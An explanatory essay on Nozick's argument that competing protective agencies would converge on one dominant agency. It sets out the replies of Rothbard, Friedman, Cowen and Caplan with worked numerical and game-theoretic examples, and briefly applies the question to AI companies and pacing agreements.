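# Would Competing Protectors End in One Dominant Power? Nozick's Argument, Its Critics and the Case of AI

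## What are protective agencies, and what does the argument claim?

A protective agency is a private firm or association that defends its clients, judges their disputes and enforces its judgments. Political philosophers use the idea to ask what would happen in a society without a government, where people had to buy protection. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, the American philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) made the influential argument that the agencies in any one area would give way to a single dominant one without anyone planning it, and that this agency would effectively be a state.

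Nozick aimed the argument at individualist anarchists, who hold that every state is immoral because it must violate people's rights to keep its monopoly on force and to protect everyone in its territory. He traced his interest in the subject to a long conversation with one of them, the economist Murray Rothbard. He set out to start where the anarchists do, with individuals who have strong rights and no government, and to show that a state would still arise.

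### The inconveniences of having no government

The argument starts from the state of nature, which the seventeenth-century English philosopher John Locke described in his *Second Treatise* as a condition without any common government. People in it may do as they like within a moral law that forbids harming anyone's life, health, liberty or possessions. Locke held that everyone may enforce this law. Nobody has authority over anybody else, so if one person may punish an offender, all may.

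Locke conceded that this would go badly, because people favour themselves and their friends and punish others too harshly when angry. He said they would lack a settled law that all accept as the measure of right and wrong, an impartial judge with the authority to apply it, and enough power to carry out a just sentence against someone who resists. He called these problems "inconveniences" and thought the proper remedy was civil government, in which people agree to form one community and give up to it their private power to punish.

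In Nozick's account of a feud, a victim overestimates the harm, takes too much in return, and so gives the offender a grievance of his own. One side may say it has finished retaliating, but the other is secure only if it knows that the first no longer feels entitled to anything, and no promise gives enough assurance of that. Both people can feel wronged even when they agree on what each of them did. A weak person may also be unable to punish a stronger adversary or collect compensation from him at all.

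Nozick disagrees with Locke about what follows. He argues that before prescribing government, one has to work out everything that people could arrange by voluntary agreement, see how much trouble remains, and ask whether the state would be worse than that trouble. This exercise leads him to the protective agency.

### From mutual help to paid protection

Weakness is the easiest of the inconveniences to cure. People who cannot face an aggressor alone can form groups with friends and neighbours in which every member answers every other member's call for help. But everyone is then permanently on call, and any member can summon the whole group merely by alleging a wrong, even if he is paranoid or wants help robbing someone under the guise of self-defence.

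Quarrels between members are harder to handle. If two members each call for help against the other, the group could refuse to take sides, but Nozick thinks few groups would survive such a policy, because factions would form and fight. An aggressor would also have good reason to join as many groups as he could, since each would then stand aside when he attacked its other members. The groups that survive therefore adopt some procedure for deciding who is in the right. They want one for quarrels with outsiders too, if only to keep out of damaging fights.

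Most people have better uses for their time than guard duty, so the group divides the labour and hires specialists. Entrepreneurs then begin to sell protection to anyone who will pay, and charge more for wider cover. A client could go to one firm for detection, another for judgment and another for punishment, but Nozick expects one agency to combine these functions, "for obvious reasons" that he does not spell out. One plausible reason is that a firm that only judged disputes would be of limited use against a loser who rejected its ruling. Nozick makes a similar point about why people today take their disputes to state courts when they could choose private arbitrators or religious courts, which is that only the state can enforce a judgment against a party who rejects it.

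The agency also has an easy way to stop its own clients from taking revenge. It refuses to protect anyone who retaliates without its permission and then suffers retaliation in turn, so it doesn't need to ban revenge in the contract. Private enforcement almost disappears among its clients, and for them the agency already does much of what a government does. This arrangement doesn't cover the clients of other agencies or the independents, people who belong to no agency and enforce their own rights.

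### The proposal to stop there

Anarcho-capitalists want competing agencies to replace the state permanently. The economist Gustave de Molinari proposed an early version of this in his 1849 article *The Production of Security*. He argued that consumers gain when producers compete and that security is a commodity like any other, so no government should have the right to prevent another from competing with it. Economists of his day made an exception for security, but he could find no reason they gave for it.

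Molinari's customers would ask whether a producer was strong enough to protect them, whether he was likely to attack them himself, and whether a rival offered better terms. They would accept penalties for their own offences, put up with some inconvenience that helped to catch offenders, and pay a regular premium. He expected each producer to serve a compact district, because policing scattered, distant clients would not cover its costs. Clients' freedom to switch to a newcomer or a neighbouring firm would keep the local firm honest. In another work of the same year, Molinari assigned protection to insurance companies. He later retreated in part from competition, to a position close to where Nozick's argument ends. Rothbard, in his preface to the Mises Institute's *The Production of Security*, reports that in a later book, which appeared in English in 1904, Molinari advocated a single private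 protection company with a monopoly.

In the Mises Institute's *Man, Economy, and State with Power and Market*, Rothbard describes defence firms that live on voluntary payments rather than taxes and have no right to forbid competitors. They would sell protection by advance subscription, and many would probably be insurance companies, which gain directly when crime falls. If two agencies' courts disagreed, the case would go to a private appeals court, and Rothbard suggests that the decision of any two courts be final. In his most detailed defence of the idea, which Econlib (2009) summarises, the law itself grows out of the courts' competition for customers. In response to the objection that disputes need one final authority, he points out that Argentinians and Ceylonese settle their private quarrels without a common government.

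Rothbard considers only briefly, in a single sentence, whether one agency might outcompete all the others in some area. He judges it unlikely because no firm would have a territorial monopoly and efficient firms could open branches elsewhere. This argument is thin, because the ability to open branches anywhere could bring competition to every town but could also let one firm come to dominate them all.

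David Friedman (1995) works out the economics more fully in *What is anarchy?* and the chapters that follow it in *The Machinery of Freedom*. The book first appeared in 1973 (Slate Star Codex, *Book Review*, 2015), a year before Nozick's. In Friedman's example, a camera catches Joe Bock carrying off a television set. The owner's agency plans to send six large employees to collect it, but Joe's agency has a contract to defend him. A fight would be expensive for both agencies, because they would have to pay their staff more for the risk and raise their rates, and an aggressive new competitor would take their customers. So they go to an arbitrator. In a settled market, each pair of agencies would have named its arbitrator in advance.

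When agencies choose an arbitrator, they also choose the law he applies, and Friedman treats law as something they bargain over. Suppose that one agency's customers value a court that uses capital punishment at $20,000 a year, while another agency's customers value a court without it at $40,000. The second agency pays the first $30,000 a year to accept a court without the death penalty, and raises its own rates by $35,000 in total. The first agency cuts its rates by $25,000. Each agency keeps $5,000, and each set of customers is $5,000 better off.

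Friedman admits that agencies might combine and make themselves a government, and he thinks the danger depends heavily on how many agencies there are. A conspiracy might work if there were only two or three in the whole United States, but if there were 10,000, the customers of any agency that began to act like a government would hire another to protect them from it. He guesses that the number would be closer to 10,000 than to 3, because present police forces suggest that an agency with a million clients would be far above the efficient size. Nozick in effect disputes that guess, arguing that the value of protection depends on how strong everyone else's protector is, so customers will not settle for a weaker one.

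### What would make an agency a state

Writers in the tradition of the sociologist Max Weber define a state by its monopoly on the use of force in a territory. Taken literally, this is too strict, since the Mafia uses force inside countries that nobody would call stateless. Nozick therefore requires a state to claim the sole right to decide who may use force, and to announce that it will punish, as far as it reasonably can, anyone it discovers using force without its permission. He also requires that everyone in the territory receive protection, or at least be entitled to it, whether or not they pay the full price. An ordinary protective agency appears to meet neither condition, because it does not announce that it will punish unauthorized force and it protects only its customers.

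His argument moves from such agencies to a state in stages:

1. **Rival agencies.** Several protective agencies sell their services in the same area, while independents look after themselves.
2. **Dominant protective agency.** One agency, or a unified network of agencies, becomes strong enough to enforce its judgments against all others in the area.
3. **Ultraminimal state.** The dominant agency alone decides who may use force, except in immediate self-defence, but protects only those who pay.
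4. **Minimal state.** The same body controls the use of force and protects everyone in the territory, and does nothing more.

Nozick observes that an ultraminimal state would become a minimal one if it handed out tax-funded vouchers for protection policies. The last stage troubles anarchists because, like the vouchers, it seems to make some people pay for others' protection. Nozick answers that the agency owes the independents protection as compensation for stopping them from enforcing their own rights.

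Nozick knows that his definition of a state is imprecise. A man who controls all the force on his quarter acre is not a state, and neither are three people on a tiny island. Almost everyone in the territory must be a client, and the independents must be in a weaker position, but he does not specify how many or how much weaker. He also loosens the control condition slightly. Early in the book, a state *claims* the sole right to decide who may use force. The dominant agency of the later chapters makes no such claim. It grants that everyone has the right to resist unreliable enforcement, but only it is strong enough to exercise that right against everyone else. Nozick calls this a de facto monopoly, and he thinks that an agency with such a monopoly, permanent institutions and full-time staff is close enough to a state to be called one.

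Friedman defines government differently, as an agency of legitimized coercion, meaning that people accept from it acts they would call crimes if anyone else did them. By this definition, an agency that claims only the rights every individual has is not a government, so Nozick's dominant agency might never become one, however strong it grew. The disagreement is therefore partly about the word "government", but under any definition there is still a dispute about whether a client who disliked the dominant agency could switch to another.

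### What would happen, and what would be permissible

Nozick makes two claims that are easy to confuse. The factual claim is that competition between protective agencies would produce a dominant one without anyone intending it. The moral claim is that a dominant agency could arise this way, and then become a minimal state, without violating anyone's rights.

The prediction of a single winner and the moral claim could each be true without the other. If criminal gangs fought over a city until one had killed off the rest, the prediction would hold, but the moral claim would fail for that case. There might also be a route to the minimal state that wronged nobody but that no real market would follow. The moral claim is also more modest in form, since Nozick holds only that the process *need not* violate rights, and one route that violates none is enough to establish that.

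Rothbard objects chiefly to the moral claim. The philosopher Eric Mack, writing for the fiftieth anniversary of Nozick's book, notes that Rothbard and Nozick both begin from Locke's natural rights, expect honest agencies to agree on ways of settling disputes, and allow those agencies to suppress outlaws who sell protection to criminals. But Rothbard objects that a would-be monopolist must also suppress or control competitors who have done nothing wrong. His objection would apply even if the monopolist had first won nearly all its customers fairly.

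The two claims also depend on different assumptions about how people behave. Nozick assumes a state of nature in which people generally, though not always, act as they ought. He chooses it because it is the best anarchy one could reasonably hope for, so a state that arose from it by permissible steps would be justified. He remarks that a story in which anarchy simply decayed into a state might resign us to the state but would not justify it. His assumption suits the moral claim well but is a less secure basis for a forecast, especially at the final stage, where the agency protects the independents because it owes them compensation. Managers who ignored that obligation might be just as likely to reach dominance, and then stop at the ultraminimal state.

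Nozick holds that showing how a state could have arisen teaches us a good deal even if no actual state arose that way. But anyone who wants to predict what real firms will do has to ask whether real markets for protection have tended towards one dominant firm.

The same question now arises for companies that develop AI systems or sell security built on them. Could one become such a power through ordinary competition, without conquering anyone? To match Nozick's dominant agency, it would have to be able to enforce its decisions against everyone else in its area, including people who had never agreed to deal with it, so a large market share would not be enough.

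## Why would competing agencies give way to one?

Suppose that a client of agency A accuses a client of agency B of robbing him. A finds the man guilty and sends people to collect compensation, but B finds him innocent and has promised to defend him. If agencies fight over such disagreements, Nozick thinks only three outcomes are worth considering: one agency always wins, each wins near its own base, or they fight evenly and agree on a common court. He argues that in every case, almost everyone in a given area ends up under one system that judges disputes and enforces rights.

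Nozick's prediction of a single dominant firm comes most directly from the case where two agencies fight and the same one always wins. The loser's clients are badly protected whenever they quarrel with the winner's clients, so they take their business to the winner.

### Why a weaker protector loses its customers

Nozick asks why a virtual monopoly would arise in protection when, in his view, one arises in other markets only because government creates and maintains it. He answers that the worth of protection is relative, since the value of being protected against the neighbours depends on how strong they are. A loaf of bread, by contrast, feeds a family just as well if the neighbours buy a better one.

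Protection, like tutoring for a competitive exam, is worth less to a customer when rivals have something better. But a second-rate tutoring firm can survive for years because it doesn't have to defeat the first-rate one. Protective agencies come into violent conflict, so Nozick concludes that two of them cannot both offer the strongest protection in the same place. He adds that the weaker policy loses value "disproportionately" as more people buy the stronger one, so customers will not settle for it for long, and the weaker companies fall into what he calls a declining spiral. He does not consider here whether a lower price might persuade customers to stay.

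Nobody in this story is trying to create a monopoly. A client who moves only wants to win his next dispute.

### A worked example

Nozick gives no figures, but some simple ones make the spiral easier to examine. Suppose agencies A and B divide a population between them, and everyone is equally likely to have a dispute with anyone else. A has a share *s* of the population and wins a fraction *p* of the disputes between its clients and B's. A client of B then loses *s* × *p* of all his disputes to A's clients, while a client of A loses (1 − *s*)(1 − *p*) of his to B's. The difference is *s* + *p* − 1.

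The figures below are for *p* = 0.7. The last column also counts disputes between clients of the same agency, assuming each side wins half of them.

| A's share of clients | B client's losses to A | A client's losses to B | Gap | Gap counting all disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

The growth of the gap from 0.30 to 0.50 is misleading as evidence of Nozick's spiral, because it leaves out disputes between clients of the same agency. As A grows, its clients quarrel less often with B's clients and more often with each other, and one of them loses each of those disputes. If only disputes between A's clients and B's are counted, even two equally strong agencies would show a gap of 0.30 when A had 80 percent of the population. If all disputes are counted, the gap is *p* − 0.5, regardless of A's size.

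A steady gap of 0.20 still gives every client of B a reason to leave, but B could keep them with a steady discount. For the gap to widen, A's chance of winning has to rise as A grows. It plausibly would, because each client who leaves B takes his fee with him, so B can afford fewer staff and weapons. If each agency's chance of winning equals its share of the clients, the gap on the full count is 0.10 when A has 60 percent of the population, 0.30 when it has 80 percent and 0.45 when it has 95 percent. B then has to offer an ever larger discount out of a shrinking income. A small accidental lead for A could start this process, so the winner need not have been the better or cheaper agency.

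The discount B needs also depends on how often its clients have disputes. Suppose a typical client has one dispute every twenty years, with $10,000 at stake. A gap of 0.20 is then worth $100 a year to him, and B might well be able to charge that much less. If he has a dispute every year, the same gap is worth $2,000 a year. Much of what an agency sells also depends less on how strong its rivals are. Patrols, alarms and the pursuit of thieves who have no agency behind them are useful to B's clients however strong A is. A small agency that answers calls quickly might therefore keep the people who seldom quarrel with A's clients.

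Clients must also be able to tell which agency is winning and be free to leave the other. Long contracts, prepaid subscriptions and ignorance would all slow B's loss of clients. Easy switching helps A to grow, but Friedman and Rothbard also rely on it to discipline bad agencies. It becomes much less useful for that purpose once B has collapsed. If an agency's strength depends on how many clients it has, a new agency with only a handful would lose nearly every dispute with A, so a client who disliked A would have no good alternative.

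A critic on Mises Wire argues that Nozick faces a dilemma. If clients cascade into the leading agency, there seems to be no reason for the process to stop before nearly everyone has joined, and if they don't, no agency becomes dominant. Near-universal membership is consistent with Nozick's factual prediction, since he expects almost everyone to join. The objection mainly threatens his later steps from dominant agency to minimal state. The cascade could also stop sooner because people differ in how often they have disputes. Someone who lives alone in the hills may find A's fee too high for a service he hardly ever needs.

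### Would the agencies fight at all?

All of this assumes that strength settles disputes. If neutral arbitrators decided them on their merits, and A's clients were in the right about as often as B's, each side would win about half. Then *p* would be close to 0.5 and the gap on the full count would be close to zero, however large A became.

In Mises Daily's *Robert Nozick and the Immaculate Conception of the State*, Rothbard calls it absurd to expect battles between agencies, for the same reasons of cost as Friedman, and adds that agreed arbitration would be a vital part of what customers were buying. He also accuses Nozick of contradicting himself. Nozick assumes that each agency tries in good faith to respect people's rights, yet in any battle between two agencies at least one must be an aggressor.

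The charge of contradiction is weak. Two agencies can look at the same evidence and reach different verdicts, so that one believes it is punishing a guilty person and the other believes it is defending an innocent one. One of them is mistaken, but it needn't be acting in bad faith.

The point about cost is better, but it shows less than Rothbard wants. Suppose again that $10,000 is at stake, that A wins 70 percent of battles, and that a battle costs each agency $1,000. After costs, A can expect $6,000 from fighting, while a neutral arbitrator would give its side $5,000 on average. A therefore does better to fight, or at least to threaten to. B can expect only $2,000 from a battle, so both agencies would prefer a settlement that gave A's side anything between $6,000 and $8,000. If a battle cost each of them $3,000, A could expect only $4,000 and would find neutral arbitration attractive. High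 costs push agencies towards a settlement, but it may favour the stronger side, in which case the weaker agency's clients still have a reason to leave.

Friedman sees this difficulty. In a later essay, *Anarchy and Efficient Law* (1996), he suggests that an agency might write into its contracts that it won't defend a customer against legitimate punishment for a crime he really committed. He still prefers arbitrators chosen in advance, but accepts that force will settle the dispute if two agencies cannot agree on one. Each agency can threaten to refuse every arbitrator, and the legal rules from which they start bargaining reflect those threats. He expects them to bargain from there to nearly efficient rules, perhaps with a larger share of the gains going to the stronger agency's customers.

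He then argues that such threats would seldom affect how agencies dealt with each other. National borders do not shift half a mile whenever one country becomes a little richer, and agencies would likewise stick to familiar rules, because constant renegotiation would burden everyone. If a firm tried to reopen its agreements, other agencies would also press it to stop. Once the market settled, an agency's success would depend mainly on how well it protected its customers, and little on whether it could defeat rivals in open warfare. The comparison with borders is fair for small changes in strength, but borders have often moved when one neighbour became much stronger than the other.

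Friedman's account of the market also suggests that size alone could help an agency, even if it was no better at fighting. He points out that legal agreements with different people are not substitutes, so if I have agreed on a court with A's clients, I still need an agreement with B's. Suppose that A has 80 percent of the population and B has the rest. B's clients then have 80 percent of their disputes with A's clients, who have only 20 percent of theirs with B's. A breakdown in the agreement therefore disrupts four times as large a share of the disputes of B's clients as of A's, and A can use this to demand better terms. The imbalance would be slight in the market Friedman expects, with thousands of small agencies of similar size, but his argument is much less reassuring once one agency has a large lead.

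Repeated dealings might restrain even a strong agency. *Public choice and the economic analysis of anarchy* (Powell and Stringham, 2009) surveys the economists and political theorists who took up the subject in the 1970s. Many of them saw anarchy as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would gain from mutual restraint but each person does better by preying on the others. Gordon Tullock concluded that the people best at using force would overpower the weak and impose a government. Michael Taylor was more hopeful. In his model, the same people meet repeatedly, and cooperation can last if its long-run benefits outweigh the short-run gain from cheating. Protective agencies also meet repeatedly, but one that expects to profit from every battle has much less to lose when cooperation ends, so Taylor's condition is easiest to meet when the agencies are fairly evenly matched.

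Customers could also punish an aggressive agency by refusing to trade with its clients. Nozick doubts that this would do much, because a boycott works only if people can find out who the clients are, and some clients may value the agency's extra protection more than the trade they lose. He thinks open plunder would be harder to sustain, because victims would not cooperate with a plunderer as citizens do with a state they consider legitimate. But the dominant agency in his argument wins by enforcing its own honest verdicts rather than by plundering.

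### Is protection a natural monopoly?

Economists call a market a natural monopoly if one firm can serve it more cheaply than two or more could. Rothbard takes Nozick to be claiming something close to this about protection and finds no support for it. He counts more than 23,000 professional arbitrators in the United States when he wrote, tens of thousands of lawyers and judges, and many firms that supply guards and night-watchmen. None of these fields shows any sign of one firm taking over each area. Insurance, he says, is a better candidate for a natural monopoly, because a larger pool of customers tends to lower premiums, yet insurers compete vigorously.

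This evidence concerns the cost of producing protection, and it is somewhat persuasive on that point. Friedman's guess about the efficient size of an agency concerns the same cost. If an agency's success depended only on its patrols, investigations and hearings, small agencies could probably compete with large ones.

Nozick's best reply is that his argument doesn't depend on those costs. He lists economies of scale among the pressures towards a single agency, but the spiral depends on who wins when two agencies clash. An agency could patrol streets more cheaply than any other and still lose every confrontation with a larger rival. When two American guard firms disagree about who owns a warehouse, they don't fight for it, because a state will enforce a court's decision against whichever loses. The same holds for arbitrators and insurers. Rothbard's examples show that many firms can coexist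 under a state that stops them from fighting, which Nozick can accept.

A fairer test would use places where no stronger body backed the competitors. Rothbard offers some, including medieval Ireland and the fairs of Champagne, which are more relevant than his count of arbitrators.

Even where strength decides, small agencies need not merge to match a large one. They could stay separate for everyday work and promise to fight together if a larger rival attacked any of them. Nozick allows that other agencies might unite like this against an outlaw, though such an alliance could itself become a dominant power. So the economics of patrolling may favour many firms while the economics of fighting favours large coalitions. Nozick's phrase "economies of scale" covers both without distinguishing them.

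### A model with several rulers

Nozick, Rothbard and Friedman argue informally. In *The market for protection and the origin of the state*, the economists Konrad and Skaperdas (2010) modelled mathematically what happens when sellers of protection compete by force. In their model, this competition typically ends with several armed rulers, who waste most of what organised protection could have saved.

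Everyone in the model chooses an occupation. Peasants grow food and bandits rob them. Each peasant has one unit of effort to divide between working and guarding his output. In the simplest example, a peasant who spends a fraction *x* of his effort on guarding produces 1 − *x* and keeps a fraction *x* of it, so he ends up with *x*(1 − *x*). He does best when *x* is one half, which leaves him with a quarter of what he could have produced in perfect safety. People move between farming and robbery until peasants and bandits do equally well, which in this example happens when half of them are bandits. Since the other half spend only half their effort working, total output is a quarter of its potential.

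Organised protection is more efficient. In the example, one guard for every four peasants, on top of the peasants' own efforts, gives perfect security. A ruler can therefore hire guards, end robbery and take the savings as tribute. The peasants gain nothing, because the ruler leaves them only what they could have kept by their own resistance.

Konrad and Skaperdas start with a sole ruler, whom they call Leviathan. Besides guards, he needs a fixed staff of "praetorians" to supervise them and help collect tribute. If the peasants can resist him as well as they could resist bandits, and this staff is small enough, total output is higher than under anarchy. If they resist him less well, output can be lower than under anarchy. Konrad and Skaperdas assume that Leviathan comes from outside rather than gaining his position by outcompeting others, so this part of the model cannot support Nozick's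 account of how a monopoly arises.

Leviathan's profits would attract challengers, and so Konrad and Skaperdas next allow anyone to become a lord. Each lord has to hire warriors as well as guards, to hold his territory against the other lords. If lord *l* has *w* warriors, one version of the model gives him this share of the peasants:

share of lord *l* = *w*ₗᵐ / (*w*₁ᵐ + *w*₂ᵐ + … + *w*ₙᵐ), with 0 < *m* ≤ 1

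The number *m* measures how effective force is. If there are only two lords and one has twice as many warriors as the other, the stronger lord holds two thirds of the peasants when *m* is 1 and about 59 percent when *m* is 0.5. The condition that *m* is at most 1 means that each extra warrior brings in fewer peasants than the one before, as long as the other lords' forces stay the same.

For a fixed number of lords, the model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no lord can gain by changing his own number of guards or warriors while the others keep theirs. All the lords then hire equally large forces and rule equal numbers of peasants. Another lord draws more people out of farming and reduces every lord's profit. In the examples Konrad and Skaperdas work out, more effective weapons (a higher *m*) make matters worse, because every lord hires more warriors and fewer guards but ends up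 with the same share as before.

In the long run, new lords keep entering until one more would earn less than a peasant. By then, nearly all the savings from organised protection go to the wages of warriors and praetorians. Total output is barely higher than with no rulers, at roughly a quarter of its potential in the simple example. Konrad and Skaperdas describe the result as "a more organized, higher-level anarchy of predatory states".

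Peasants might instead protect themselves, much as Nozick's neighbours do before they hire professionals. Without lords, these self-governing communities would be the best arrangement in the model for both peasants and bandits. They tend to stay small, because each member of a group of *k* gets only 1/*k* of the benefit of what he adds to the common defence and is tempted to leave the effort to others. When there are lords, small communities have to spend heavily on warriors to keep them out. In the one case that Konrad and Skaperdas solve in full, community members are always worse off than peasants under a lord. Konrad and Skaperdas found no example in which self-government survived, though they do not claim to have ruled it out.

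### Why the model does not end in one firm

The most important difference from Nozick's market is that the peasants cannot leave. They stay on the land while the lords fight over it, and they would have no reason to move even if they could, because every lord lets them keep the same amount. Nozick's spiral depends entirely on clients deserting a losing agency for a winning one.

Diminishing returns to force would not be enough to stop that spiral. The two-agency example shows this if the model's formula for dividing peasants also determines how often A's clients win, and each agency's force is proportional to its number of clients. If *m* is 1, the gap on the full count grows from 0.10 to 0.30 as A's share of the population rises from 60 to 80 percent. If *m* is 0.5, the gap is smaller but still grows, from about 0.05 to 0.17. In both cases, clients who were free to move would drift towards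 the larger agency unless the smaller one could offset its weakness with lower prices or better service.

Entry is also much easier for a lord than for a new protective agency. A lord who raises as many warriors as his rivals immediately holds as much territory as they do. In Nozick's account, a new agency has to attract clients before it has the income to defend them, and few people will join while it is weak. An investor could overcome this by paying for a large force in advance, so the barrier is partly financial.

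The formula also guarantees that a lord with any warriors keeps something, unlike a contest that one side always wins. The lords cannot merge or sign treaties, although either a merger or arbitration of the kind Friedman describes would save them the cost of their warriors. The model therefore excludes one of the main routes to a single ruler and one of the main routes to peaceful competition.

Each lord is also the only protector of his own peasants, so the model conflicts less with Nozick's claim, which is about one dominant agency in each area. The model does give reason to doubt that these areas would keep growing until one power held them all. It also gives no reason to expect the winners to respect people's rights, which Nozick's agencies try to do.

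The model gives Rothbard and Friedman little support either. More competition makes things worse in it, because the lords compete with warriors and never with lower prices. A lord cannot credibly promise to take less than his strength allows, and his peasants have no other supplier to turn to if he breaks his word. Konrad and Skaperdas think this describes most of history, from ancient Mesopotamia to medieval Europe, as well as the territories of modern warlords and mafias. They accept that governments today often compete for mobile residents with lower taxes and better services. A market in which people can leave one provider for another is much closer to what Rothbard and Friedman have in mind, but Nozick's spiral could also start there.

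## If agencies can cooperate to keep the peace, can they also form a cartel?

Konrad and Skaperdas leave treaties out of their model, but Friedman and Rothbard depend on agreed arbitration to keep their agencies at peace. The economist Tyler Cowen thinks such agreements would lead back to a state. In *Law as a Public Good* (1992), he argued that agencies able to cooperate for peace could use the same arrangements to form a cartel, a group of firms that agree not to compete. The agencies could then share a monopoly without one having to defeat the others, as happens in Nozick's spiral.

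### Why protection is a network industry

Cartels tend to break down because members secretly cut prices and because high prices attract newcomers. Colluding supermarkets could do little about either, since a shop doesn't need its rivals' help to sell food. Cowen (1994), in *Rejoinder to David Friedman on the Economics of Anarchy*, argues that protection is different because it is a network industry, where a firm needs its competitors' cooperation to win customers. He would happily shop at a supermarket during a price war, but he would not hire an agency whose decisions other agencies ignored.

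Agencies with different laws must also jointly supply a final decision when their clients clash. Cowen expects them to form an adjudication network, a set of agencies that accept common rules or courts for these disputes. The network must be able to deal with an outlaw agency that rejects its decisions. It could attack the outlaw, or cut off relations so that the outlaw's clients can never get a peaceful settlement. Either method would work equally well against a newcomer or an honest agency that undercut the members' prices. The members could then divide up the territory and impose taxes.

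The collusion dilemma is that whatever lets rival agencies cooperate for peace may also let them suppress competition. In *The Costs of Cooperation*, Cowen and Daniel Sutter (1999) generalise it to public goods, which benefit everyone in a group, including those who didn't help to provide them. They argue that the conditions that let people provide public goods also support business cartels and racial discrimination. For the agencies, a cartel and the punishment of outlaws are both public goods. Cowen accuses anarchists of inconsistency because they expect agencies to succeed at punishing outlaws but fail at collusion.

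Cowen replies similarly to Friedman's guess that there would be thousands of agencies. Police forces and local governments are numerous today and still collude, he says, so what matters is how many bodies can give a final ruling. If there were too many agencies to organise a cartel, there would also be too many to organise the punishment of outlaws. At best, large numbers would keep the cartels regional, and he regards a regional cartel as a small government.

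### Contracts between pairs of agencies

In *Law as a Private Good* (1994), which Powell and Stringham summarise, Friedman argues that agencies sign contracts in pairs and don't need a network. He compares these contracts to those between grocery stores and their suppliers, which do not help grocers collude. Two agencies that share an arbitrator can stop dealing with each other, but neither can expel anyone from the market.

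He also thinks the cost of fighting would ruin outlaw agencies even without organised punishment. Cowen replies that an outlaw agency need not fight over everything. It might attract business by promising never to hand over a guilty client. That would probably put off honest customers, who would not want to pay to defend habitual criminals, but the agency could still survive on the criminals' fees if crime paid well enough.

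Pairwise contracts become less practical as the number of agencies grows. Ten agencies can form 45 pairs, a hundred can form 4,950, and the 10,000 in Friedman's guess can form nearly 50 million. Most of these pairs would never need a contract, since their clients would never meet. But in a large city with many agencies, joining one network would be much simpler than negotiating with every rival. The large number of agencies that Friedman relies on to prevent a conspiracy therefore also makes a central network more attractive.

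### Two kinds of boycott

The economist Bryan Caplan accepted that Cowen had made the best case yet against competing agencies, but thought Cowen had failed to distinguish two kinds of boycott. In *Outline of a Critique of Tyler Cowen's "Law as a Public Good"*, Caplan (1993) calls a boycott self-interested if each participant benefits from its own refusal to deal, as when people avoid a known cheat. He calls a boycott altruistic if it benefits the group but leaves the participant worse off, even if the group is a cartel with selfish aims.

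Suppose ten agencies serve a city, and each earns 10 a year if they all keep prices high and 6 if they compete. One of them starts to cut its prices. If the other nine tolerate this, they have to match its prices, and every agency earns 6. If they refuse to settle disputes with the price-cutter, its clients leave and the cartel survives, but each of the nine loses 1 in dealings with it and so earns 9. The boycott therefore raises their combined income from 54 to 81.

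Even so, each member would usually prefer to leave the boycott to the others. Suppose it succeeds if at least seven of the nine take part. One member's income then depends on how many of the other eight do so:

| Others taking part | Income if this member joins | Income if it keeps dealing |
|---|---|---|
| 7 or 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Exactly 6 | 9 | 6 |
| 5 or fewer | 5 | 6 |

An agency gains by joining the boycott only when exactly six others join, because its choice then decides whether the boycott works. With ten agencies that could happen, and a boycott by exactly seven could hold, although the two that stayed out would be better off than the seven. With hundreds of agencies, one agency's choice would hardly ever decide the outcome.

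Suppose instead that the tenth agency is an outlaw that ignores rulings and attacks the staff who come to enforce them, so that a member loses 3 on balance by dealing with it. In a competitive market, a member then earns 6 if it boycotts the outlaw and 3 if it deals with it, whatever the others do, so each member will boycott it without pressure from the others.

Caplan and Edward Stringham (2003), in *Networks, law, and the paradox of cooperation*, base their reply to Cowen on this difference. An agreement to shun outlaws is self-enforcing, meaning that each party gains by keeping it as long as the others do. An agreement to shun price-cutters usually isn't, so one can consistently expect agencies to cooperate against outlaws but fail to sustain a cartel. The same test applies to other agreements among rivals, including pacing agreements, in which AI developers commit to slow capability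 work so that safety work can keep up.

### When one decision binds every member

The outcome changes if the ten agencies send all their disputes to one central court. The other nine can then vote to expel the price-cutter, and the court will stop hearing its cases. No member risks boycotting alone, because the vote decides whether all nine boycott or none do. Each earns 9 if all boycott and 6 if none do, so each votes for expulsion.

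A member could still settle disputes with the expelled agency privately and earn 10, but the network could threaten to expel that member too. Suppose an expelled agency earns only 2. If the network detects private dealing with probability *q*, a disloyal member can expect 10 − 8*q*. This is less than 9 whenever *q* is above one in eight, so the threat can deter private dealing even if the network would miss most of it.

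But the threat of expulsion works only if few agencies rebel. If each expulsion lowers every remaining member's earnings by another 1, they earn 7 after three expulsions but only 6 after four, no more than they would earn by competing. Four agencies that rebelled together could therefore break the cartel, especially if they set up their own court.

Cowen and Sutter (2005), in *Conflict, Cooperation and Competition in Anarchy*, accept that collusion takes more organisation than arbitration, but argue that the gap is small because arbitration already takes far more organisation than a simple convention such as driving on the right. In their example, a client of an agency called Able accuses a client of another called Baker. Each agency can challenge the other or back down. Each would most like to challenge while the other backs down, but would rather back down than fight. In the two stable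 outcomes, either Able gives way or Baker does. Both are peaceful, but if the accusation is true and Able gives way, the victim gets nothing. If the agencies expect to meet often, each also has a reason to fight early on to establish that the other will yield.

An arbitrator can solve this by deciding from the evidence which side should back down. Game theorists call the result a correlated equilibrium, in which each player does best to follow a shared signal if the other does. But the agencies have to choose arbitrators, agree on rules, admit new members and punish those that defy a ruling, and they have to keep doing this as arbitrators retire and new agencies appear. A group with standing procedures for all this already has most of what it needs to expel a member for cutting prices.

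### Keeping newcomers out

Cowen and Sutter put most weight on the exclusion of newcomers. Suppose an agency called Young Guns enters the market, and the network votes not to admit it and forbids members to arbitrate with outsiders. Young Guns must then either fight constantly or keep backing down. Caplan and Stringham's reasoning implies that Able will defy the ban and make a reasonable deal with Young Guns, because Able would have to pay for a fight that benefited the whole network.

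Cowen and Sutter give several reasons why Able might stand firm anyway. It could lose its place in the network if it made a deal, and it could lose customers to tougher members if it backed down. If Young Guns yields instead, Able's client wins the dispute. The network might help Able in a fight, and it could refuse to employ any arbitrator who heard an outsider's case, which would make private deals easier to detect. It could also offer Young Guns biased arbitration just fair enough to prevent a war.

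Young Guns' small size makes this more plausible, for the same reason that a large agency can demand better terms from a small one. If Young Guns has only 1 percent of the city's clients, Able loses little by refusing to arbitrate with it, while the refusal makes Young Guns' protection nearly worthless. This is a serious problem for Friedman, who relies on new competitors to discipline existing agencies.

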